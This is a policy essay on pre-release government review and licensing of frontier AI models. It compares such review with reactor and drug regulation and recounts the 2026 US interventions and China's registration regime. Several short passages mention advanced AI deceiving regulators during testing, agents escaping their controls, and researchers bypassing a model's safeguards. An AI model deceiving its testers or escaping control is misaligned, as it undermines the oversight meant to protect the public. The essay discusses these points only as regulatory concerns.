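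Dozens of reactors opened after 1975, including some that utilities began building after the NRC existed, so the claim about new plants is wrong as stated. However, no reactor ordered after 1974 opened until Vogtle 3 in 2023. Regulation contributed to that, but slower growth in demand for electricity probably mattered more. An AI company facing strong demand might therefore persist with a review that a utility in 1980 would have abandoned.

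Opponents of a pause use the same history. Matthew Barnett cited nuclear construction as an industry that strict regulators nearly halted for decades. He feared that a pause on AI could last much longer than its supporters intended.

Alexander has since argued that the AI safety rules under discussion would be cheap. According to Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, he puts their cost at 1 to 2 per cent, partly by comparing about $25 million for testing with $25 billion for training. That comparison leaves out the revenue a developer loses if it has to wait for the results.

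### When the worst outcome is irreversible

The trade-off changes greatly if the worst accident could kill everyone. In the reactor example, the longer review lowered the total risk of a severe accident from 0.4 per cent to about 0.37 per cent. If that accident would kill eight billion people, the same reduction would save about 2.2 million lives on average, and a delay that caused thousands of deaths would be easy to justify.

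An irreversible disaster also leaves no chance to learn. The NRC started with imperfect rules and improved them after accidents, but a regulator can do that only if the country survives the accidents. If it might not, the regulator has to find the fault in advance, which is a good reason to accept more mistaken refusals.

Even when the stakes are high, a longer review might reduce the risk very little. Alexander points out that an advanced AI might deceive regulators into thinking it was safe, or be dangerous even while they were testing it. He suggests that people who expect this may prefer a total stop.

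Blocking a technology might be irreversible too. Alexander put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20 per cent, but thought that without AI there was a more than even chance of catastrophe or severe decline within a century. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* uses nuclear power to argue against such pessimism. It says that regulating reactors probably slowed American economic growth, but that other industries kept innovating and the following 45 years were not catastrophic. Even on his own estimates, Alexander thought short, carefully designed pauses could make AI much safer without adding much to the other dangers.

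## How governments have held back AI models in practice

In June 2026 the US government made one leading AI model unavailable to its users for 19 days, then delayed the general release of another for 13 days. No law required either developer to get permission before a release. These are the only two cases in which anyone can measure a government's effect on an AI release date in days. Developers also chose to hold back models that year, sometimes for longer.

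### Executive Order 14409

The order began with Mythos, an Anthropic model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 and let only a few organisations use it. In May the Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. President Trump signed the order on 2 June, after officials had argued for weeks about how restrictive and compulsory the testing should be.

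The text, in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a process with three steps.

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, using classified tests of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks.
2. If the model counts, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
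3. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get the model early, partly so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days for government review come before the trusted partners get the model. The order sets no limit on how long the partners can have it to themselves, so a model could finish its review on time and still reach the public months later.

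Every step is voluntary. Section 3(c) adds that nothing in that part of the order authorises a compulsory licence or clearance for new models. But another section leaves agencies' existing legal powers untouched, and a third prevents companies from using the order to claim any right against the government in court, so a developer could not sue based on section 3(c) alone.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order did not define a covered frontier model and relied on agencies' existing funds. It also warns that dangerous models could escape review if a major developer declined to take part, and that 30 days might be too short to find the risks.

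### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it for defensive security work. The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had helped Anthropic test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

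At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a government letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two models. Mondaq's *License To Model* reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Because it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, it switched off both models for everyone. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, the letter required export licences before any foreign person could use the models, and the government never published the letter.

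The US government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that other public models could do the same things without any workaround. It said that applying this standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

Anthropic strengthened the safeguard anyway, although this meant blocking more harmless requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that government researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is right, the government recalled a model whose original safeguards its own testers thought highly of. But most of the public evidence about the weakness comes from Anthropic, which had a strong incentive to play it down.

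The government relaxed the controls in stages. On 26 June it let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a "fragile truce". Mythos 5 was still limited to approved American institutions in July, so some foreign partners had to wait beyond the end of the controls.

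Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tied the decision to promises from Anthropic, including one to proactively detect and address security problems, according to DW. Anthropic also published its own commitments to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, assign staff to work beside government testers, and supply computing power for government research. Some of this was already happening. A licence could contain very similar conditions, but it would normally also set out the consequences of breaking them.

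The recall probably did more damage than a launch delay of the same length would have, because customers had already started using Fable 5. At a summit in June, President Macron of France warned that an American power to "turn off the switch" would hurt both the economies that build on American AI and the companies that sell it. Chinese developers faced no such controls, and one of them, Z.ai, released a strong model that anyone could download in mid-June, while Fable 5 was unavailable.

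### GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month and planned to release it to everyone on 26 June. Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to release it to a small group first. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

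About 20 companies got access to GPT-5.6 on 26 June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government approved them, while OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) mentions only that OpenAI had told the government who was taking part. OpenAI accepted the restriction as a short-term step but did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default".

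The government cleared GPT-5.6 for general release by 8 July, and OpenAI launched it on 9 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Sam Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, during which OpenAI made many changes.

The estimate of a 13-day delay could be too high or too low. It would be too high if OpenAI would have held back some customers without the request. OpenAI had expected that it might have to stagger the release, and gave uncertainty about the model's abilities as one reason. The estimate would be too low if the month of previews had already pushed the planned date back to 26 June, though the previews added no delay if they ran alongside OpenAI's own testing.

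If a model's revenue halves every four months, as in the earlier illustration, launching 13 days late would cost about 7 per cent of its lifetime revenue. OpenAI probably lost less, because its closest American rival was also under restrictions for the first few days.

### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the order's deadline at the start of August and explained it to selected companies on 4 August. They do not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models it covers.

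People briefed on the framework described some of its contents in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The framework covers closed models, those kept on the developer's own servers, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition. Developers with less advanced models will probably fall outside it.

The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. If the aim is to prevent misuse, this exclusion is the weakest part of the reported design. The government could order Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 because the model ran on computers that Anthropic controlled or rented. Nobody can recall an open model once thousands of people have copied it, so reviewing models before release matters more for open models than for closed ones. The exclusion makes more sense as a way to help American open models compete with Chinese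 ones.

Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were close to finished. This makes the tests more informative, because an early version may behave quite differently from the product. But it also means that testing holds developers up when a delay hurts them most.

During the 30-day review, the model would have to stay in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who used it and limits on employees' access. These rules could stop someone from stealing a dangerous model before its release. If the limits apply to the developer's own researchers, they could also slow work on its next model, much like the waiting period Amodei has proposed.

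Several officials from different parts of the administration, rather than a single agency, will conduct each review, so a developer may have to satisfy whichever official is slowest or most worried. The reported terms don't cover what happens if the officials disagree or take longer than 30 days.

It is also unclear whether other governments can test a model before release, as Britain's institute did with Fable 5. Under the framework, a foreign government might need to be one of the "trusted partners", and the White House has not said whether any qualify.

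### Who does the testing

In the autumn, the government renamed the Commerce Department's testing centre from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. A company can pay the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) five to ten times CAISSI's annual budget in fees for a single combined licence, although those fees cover several years of review.

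The centre has also lacked stable leadership. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute now fills in. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, the centre has stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear politics could influence its findings, while others think closeness to the president could bring it more money and attention.

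On Hyperdimensional, Ball mentions reports that the centre's staff were under a stop-work order for much of the period after Anthropic announced Mythos and could not talk to other agencies. But they tested Fable's safeguards in June and assessed a Chinese model in July. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes guidance they also helped write for developers on AI agents that escape their controls.

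The centre's weakness may matter less than it seems, because under the order the NSA decides which models count as covered frontier models, and it has far more experience with cyberattacks. But the NSA's tests of AI models are classified, so outsiders cannot tell how many people it has for the work or how skilled they are.

### Days of delay, including later releases

The table separates delays that the government caused from those that developers chose. Some of the developers' delays were to training, and a two-week pause in training does not necessarily delay a release by two weeks.

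| Model | What happened | Who held it back | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos, first version | Limited to a few organisations from April; public got a similar model on 9 June | Anthropic | 40 to 69 |
| Fable 5 | Withdrawn 12 June, restored 1 July | Government | 19 |
| Mythos 5 | Withdrawn 12 June, restored to some American organisations from 26 June | Government | 14 or more |
| GPT-5.6 | Limited 26 June, general release 9 July | Government | 13 |
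| Fable 5.1 | General release 1 September | No reported delay | — |
| GPT-6 Astra | Release began 3 September, after a pause in some training | OpenAI | 14, in training |
| GPT-6.1 | OpenAI pulled a release in late September | OpenAI | Unknown |
| Fable 5.2 | General release in November | No reported delay | — |
| Anthropic's next model | Initial training postponed | Anthropic | 42 or more, in training |

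Anthropic's restriction on the first Mythos lasted longer than either government delay to a general release. It ended when the company judged its safeguards strong enough to offer a model of that class to everyone, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes. Anthropic still restricts the versions with fewer safeguards. When it released Fable 5.1, it limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

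After the Hugging Face break-in in July, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it meant to release and used the time to improve security and monitoring, according to Standart's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*. It released GPT-6 Astra in September, first to some cybersecurity customers and then to other paying customers, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. Later that month, Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, expected GPT-6.1 to be late as well.

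The government restricted GPT-5.6 even though OpenAI judged that it did not reach the "critical" level of cyber capability. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach that level, yet there is no report of the government holding it back. OpenAI did block Astra from the most advanced cyber tasks, which may have satisfied officials. They may also have tested it privately in August under the new framework, or become less willing to interfere.

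The lack of reported delays since July is therefore weak evidence that government review no longer takes time. If a developer expects a 30-day review and plans its launch date around it, the model comes out on schedule even though the review took time. Ehrlich's study of reactor delays had the same problem.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* confirms that the model is available to ordinary subscribers as well as companies. Anthropic has released two new versions of Fable to the public since the June recall, so the recall does not seem to have kept the company from selling its best models for long.

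### Whether this is licensing

When the president signed the order, Ball, who used to work on AI policy in the Trump White House, argued that its voluntary tests would become compulsory approval in practice. By late June he thought he had been right. He also predicted that officials would refuse every request for a general release until they had a safety standard. That was too pessimistic, since they cleared GPT-5.6 within about two weeks, though without publishing a standard.

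Adam Conner makes the fullest case for this view in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. He argues that the government now makes most of the decisions a licensing agency would make, including what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. OpenAI accepted limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks after seeing what happened to Anthropic. Even if nobody threatened OpenAI, it had good reason to think refusing would be risky.

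Conner accepts that the June export controls may have been legitimate. He worries more about secrecy, which could let a president approve one company's model and delay its rival's, or give one political party early access before an election. He doesn't claim that either has happened, though he notes that the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over military contracts. He wants Congress to give the government a temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure and court review.

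The administration says the system is voluntary. A person familiar with the GPT-5.6 talks told Axios that officials stepped in because the model's abilities were similar to those of Mythos, not because they had decided to intervene more in general. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the message to technology companies at a White House meeting on 29 September was to press ahead and police themselves.

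The administration has since relied on an accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and to aim to have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of these milestones requires government approval before a release.

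In June the Commerce Department required export licences for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so for foreign users this was licensing under an existing law. Conner calls the requirement a "stark contradiction" of the order's promise not to create a licence. It went against the spirit of that promise but not its wording, because the department used older powers that the order had not changed.

GPT-5.6 is the clearest case of de facto licensing. OpenAI waited for government permission to release it, although no law required this. This kind of control can be harder to challenge than a formal licence, because a company that agrees to a request has no official refusal to contest in court.

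Little public evidence of de facto licensing has emerged since September. The government kept its export powers and its secret framework, so it could hold back another model at short notice, but nobody has reported that it has done so.

### China's registration system

China has a formal approval process. Its interim rules on generative AI, which took effect on 15 August 2023, require a security assessment and registration for public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice, that includes most chatbots. Companies do not have to register models they use only internally or offer only abroad.

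Registration has three main steps.

1. The company checks its training data and tests its service against a technical standard. The 2024 version calls for at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from subversion of the state to discrimination and leaks of personal information.
2. It applies to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, which reviews the documents and can test the service.
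3. The provincial office passes the application to the national CAC, which carries out its own review and issues a registration number.

A company that builds an app on another company's registered model can usually follow a simpler local procedure. The CAC reported that 302 services had completed the full national registration by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year, and that another 105 apps had used the local procedure.

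Waiting times are harder to establish. The CAC publishes the names of approved services but not when they applied or how many applicants gave up, so outsiders cannot calculate an average. Baidu unveiled its chatbot, Ernie Bot, on 16 March 2023 and opened it to the public on 31 August, 168 days later, but the rules had been in force for only the last 16 of those days. Lawyers who handle registrations generally tell companies to allow several months.

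Even an accurate average of Chinese review times would be a poor guide to how long an American safety review should take. Much of the Chinese review concerns political content, and a company may spend months adjusting its chatbot's answers to sensitive questions. Testing whether a model can carry out a cyberattack requires different experts and could take much more or less time.

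## Which effects would carry over to AI

Evidence about an effect in an older industry applies to AI only if AI shares the feature that made the effect strong. Late rule changes were expensive for reactors partly because crews had to cut into finished concrete. AI developers don't face that expense, so rules that change midway should hurt them less than they hurt utilities. However, having to wait with a finished product while rivals carry on should hurt developers more than it hurt utilities.

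### How AI models differ from reactors, drugs and aircraft

| | Reactors | Drugs | Aircraft | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of project | About ten years | More than ten years | Many years; 14 expected for the 777X | Months |
| When the company spends most of the money | During construction, before it may operate | On trials, before it applies for approval | On design and testing, before certification | On research and training, before release |
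| Correcting a fault after release | Possible, but slow and expensive | Warnings or withdrawal, too late for patients already harmed | Grounding and repair | Within hours on the developer's servers; never for weights that others have copied |
| Safety tests | Settled for water-cooled designs | Settled | Mostly settled, with special conditions for new features | Unsettled, and out of date within months |
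| Separate approval for copies | Yes, for each plant | No | The design needs one approval and manufacturing another | No, but an update might need one |
| Do rivals abroad escape the rule? | Not if they build in the United States | Not if they sell there | Not if they sell there | Partly, because anyone can download open Chinese models |

Safety tests may matter most in determining which effects carry over to AI. In a short essay on insurance, Reddy explains that nuclear insurers could estimate risks because reactor designs were fairly stable, physics limited the ways they could fail, and past incidents provided data. AI systems change quickly, and there is no historical rate of catastrophes, so a regulator would have the same difficulty estimating their risks as an insurer.

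### Which effects should be stronger or weaker

Waiting for a decision should hurt an AI developer more than it hurt a utility if the developer waits alone. By the earlier estimates, a one-month wait would cost that developer 6 to 16 per cent of a model's revenue, but less than 1 per cent if all its competitors waited too. Idle equipment should be a smaller problem for AI developers than it was for utilities, because developers can use their computers for other work.

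New requirements midway through a project should also do less damage in AI, because developers can often comply without redoing much work. Anthropic satisfied the government's complaint about Fable 5 in under three weeks by strengthening a safeguard. A late rule about training data could do much more damage, since the developer might have to repeat the training. AI projects are also shorter, which reduces the delay in months but not as a share of the project. By the formula used earlier for reactors, four new rules a year that each add a month would stretch a six-month project to nine months, the same 50 per cent increase as for a six-year one.

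The cost of meeting requirements known from the start is unknown, because nobody has written most of the standards. Unlike extra pumps at a chemical plant, safeguards can also make the product less useful. The stronger safeguard on Fable 5 made it slightly less useful to customers while it was in place, because it blocked more harmless requests.

Cancellations should be rarer among the largest AI developers than they were among utilities, which gave up on reactors mainly because demand slowed. Anthropic's customers, by contrast, want more computing than it can supply. A developer facing a long review would be more likely to skip a version than to leave the business. The effect on newcomers is harder to predict. When the FDA relaxed its rules for some devices, many more companies applied for the first time, but building a frontier model costs so much that few companies would try even if no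 licence were required.

Approving one design for many copies should save more work with AI than it did with reactors, because a regulator can approve a model once and millions of people can use identical copies, with no new sites to inspect. The saving doesn't extend to the next model, which may behave quite differently. Identical copies also mean that a fault in a popular model reaches all its users at once.

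Rushed approvals could be a bigger problem for an AI regulator than for the FDA. Drug reviewers know which trials they want to see, but an AI reviewer with 30 days and no settled tests may have to decide what to check before checking it. The regulator would probably also depend heavily on company staff and outside evaluators, which could repeat the faults in the FAA's arrangement with Boeing.

No one knows whether a longer review would make AI safer. Benson needed 36 years of incident reports to link longer reactor reviews to fewer minor faults, and could not show that the longer reviews were the cause. Most AI models leave the market long before anyone could collect a comparable record.

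### A queue for approval

In a hypothetical example, five developers each submit a model every eight weeks, or about 32 models a year. One review team takes 30 days per model and clears about 12 a year, leaving about 20 waiting at the end of the year. The last of these will wait about 20 months for a decision, and by then its developer will have finished about ten newer models.

The eight-week interval is realistic. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the critical newsletter Tech Trenches.

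In practice, developers would submit fewer models to such a queue. With room for 12 reviews a year, each developer might submit one model every five months, and each release would be a bigger jump. An editorial from The Economist, carried by Mint in the summer of 2026, warns that if regulators held back several generations of models, the few people with access would gain great power, and the eventual release could cause chaos. It argues that societies adapt better when improvements arrive gradually.

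With enough teams working in parallel, every model would come out 30 days later, but each developer would still release one every eight weeks. On average, reviewers would be working on 2.7 models at once, so three teams could just about keep up. Five teams would prevent any queue, even if all the developers submitted on the same day.

If each review took 60 days, a developer would submit its next model before the regulator had finished reviewing the last one. The average number of models under review would double to 5.3, and the regulator would need ten teams to be sure of avoiding a queue.

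With deemed approval after 30 days, the single team would examine 12 models a year and the other 20 would reach the public unexamined.

### Models that are already in use

A developer can use a model internally as soon as training ends, even if it needs approval to release the model, whereas a utility gets no electricity from a reactor until the reactor starts up. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June 2026. A licence for public release would not have restricted the company's own use of the model in those four months.

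Internal use matters because models help build their successors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. A rule that delayed only public releases could therefore widen the gap between the models a company has and those everyone else can use.

Rules on internal use are harder to enforce. Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic can verify its six-week training delay or its 14-day wait before using a new model for research. Evaluators inside the company could check computer logs to see when a training run started. They would have more trouble deciding which research qualifies for the safety exemption, because research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it more capable.

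### Updates after approval

After a regulator approved an AI model, its developer could make it more dangerous without changing the model itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that a system's abilities depend increasingly on the software around the model and on how much computing it can use to answer a question. Reactor owners also change their plants after licensing, and the reactors at Vogtle had needed 195 licence amendments by August 2023. But a reactor doesn't become more powerful when someone connects it to new software, as an AI model can.

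Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider models that keep learning after release. Approval would apply to a version that might no longer exist a week later, so the regulator would have to monitor the system continuously or limit how far it could change.

Anthropic's June framework (2026) offers one way to separate big updates from small ones. It would require new safety documents when a developer releases a model that is materially more capable in one of four areas of risk or has materially weaker safeguards than a comparable earlier model. Routine fixes would not need them. But the developer would normally be the first to judge what counts as "materially", so a regulator would need to check some of the updates that developers considered minor.

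### Open weights

The policy writer Leicht writes in *Locked Down* that the safeguards that persuaded the government to restore Fable 5 would not work for an open model. Anthropic used classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests, but anyone who downloads a model can train such protections out of it.

A regulator reviewing an open model should test what the model can do without safeguards. The regulator can block an open model only before its release, so an extra month of review is easier to justify than it would be for an equally capable closed model.

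### Tests that go out of date

A detailed list of tests tells developers what to expect but may soon miss the main dangers. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with broad principles, supervising closely how developers apply them, and writing more specific rules as knowledge improves. This advice assumes that frontier developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty. Pindyck's calculations suggest that utilities coped badly with it, but they were committing money for a decade, whereas a developer that misjudges what a principle requires can adjust its next model within months.

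In *Regulating AI Development*, the physicist Koonin (2026) doubts that safety tests can work as a condition for release, because the risks are so broad, models have so many uses, and the technology changes so fast. He would require developers to keep detailed safety records that a government body could inspect. Developers would then not have to queue for approval before release, but this approach relies on officials acting on what they read.

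### Whether foreign competition makes delay self-defeating

Koonin argues that inspectors can detect uranium enrichment, but that a data centre training an AI model looks like one forecasting the weather. He also points out that researchers publish their methods and developers can rent the chips. In his view, democracies would obey a shared limit openly while authoritarian states could cheat, so he calls a rule that slows only Western developers "strategic abdication dressed in the language of precaution". He adds that a developer could escape a domestic regulator by moving abroad or publishing its model.

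The Mint editorial also says a permanent block is unworkable because China's best models are only months behind and most are open. The United States could ban them, but Chinese developers would still have a huge home market.

Koonin's example of an undetectable project is a model with 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Frontier models are much larger, and their development is easier to obstruct. Z.ai designed its next flagship model with about 3 trillion parameters and planned to release it in November 2026. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that new American limits on computing could delay the release until 2027. Z.ai's Chinese rival Moonshot usually goes six months between major releases, but expects to need a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing. These accounts come from unnamed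 people familiar with the companies. Z.ai did release a smaller model in the meantime.

Amodei wants to combine rules for American developers with such restrictions, including limits on China's remote use of data centres, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei believes and that the objection is manageable.

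Chinese developers also train their models on the answers of stronger American models, a method called distillation. Delaying an American release delays their access to those answers, so it also partly slows the rivals who were expected to benefit.

A rule uses up more of the lead if its delays add up from one model to the next. A 30-day review with enough reviewers makes every release 30 days later, but the delay does not grow with each release. A required wait before a model may help build its successor slows development in every generation. If a new model would let researchers work 20 per cent faster than the old one, waiting 60 days to use it would set them back ten days. If it would double their speed, the same wait would set them back 30 days, and they would lose time again with the next model.

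How long a delay remains useful also depends on its purpose. A delay meant to keep a hacking tool from criminals works only until someone abroad releases an equivalent, though software companies can use those months to fix flaws. A delay meant to prevent an American model from escaping its developer's control is still useful even if a similar Chinese model exists. Short delays are therefore unlikely to defeat their own purpose, but long or repeated ones could, especially without limits on chips.

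### Design choices

Publishing the licensing criteria should shorten reviews without weakening them. Medical devices spent less time in review after the FDA published guidelines. hightechir observes in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that, under the current American framework for AI, a developer has to approach the government just to learn whether the framework covers its model. The regulator could publish the capabilities that concern it and the test results that would lead to a refusal, but keep the questions secret so that developers couldn't train models to pass the tests.

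Developers could also get firm protection from requirements that change during a review. The regulator would fix the list of tests when it accepted an application, and new tests would apply from the next model. This rule could leave a reactor with outdated protections for decades, but the public would give up little with AI because the next model might arrive in eight weeks. The regulator would still need an exception for newly discovered, severe dangers, and would have to explain in writing why a new test could not wait for the next model.

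Reviewers cost less than delay. If each of the five teams in the queue example had 20 people at $500,000 a person, together they would cost $50 million a year. That is five times the budget of the government's testing centre, but far less than the roughly $900 million that a month's delay to one model cost in the earlier illustration. Fees on developers could pay for the reviewers. Anthropic also suggests pooling funding for outside evaluators and assigning highly rated ones to developers at random, so that companies can't choose the most lenient.

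The effect of a missed review deadline should depend on whether a mistaken approval can be reversed. If the regulator misses its deadline for a closed model, the developer could release it to a limited group and expand access later. Automatic approval is much riskier for an open model, so a missed deadline might instead trigger a quick hearing where officials must justify taking more time. In both cases, publishing the total time from submission to decision would discourage officials from pausing the deadline by asking needless questions.

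Appeals have to be quick to be useful. If revenue halves every four months, a developer that waits alone through a four-month lawsuit loses half of the model's revenue even if it wins. Anthropic's framework lists several safeguards that Congress could combine. One would require the agency to ask a court to impose any penalty or ban, except for temporary orders against imminent dangers, which would lapse unless the court upheld them. Others would require the agency to treat equally capable models alike and give developers fast judicial review. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress would also consider letting Congress override a restriction.

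Another of Anthropic's options would let the agency act only on specific violations, such as a missing report, an unqualified evaluator, or an assessment that found a significant risk of catastrophe. This would make it harder for officials to punish a company they disliked. It would also stop them from acting on their own judgment if the developer and its evaluator had both missed a danger, as Boeing and the FAA's certification engineers did with MCAS.
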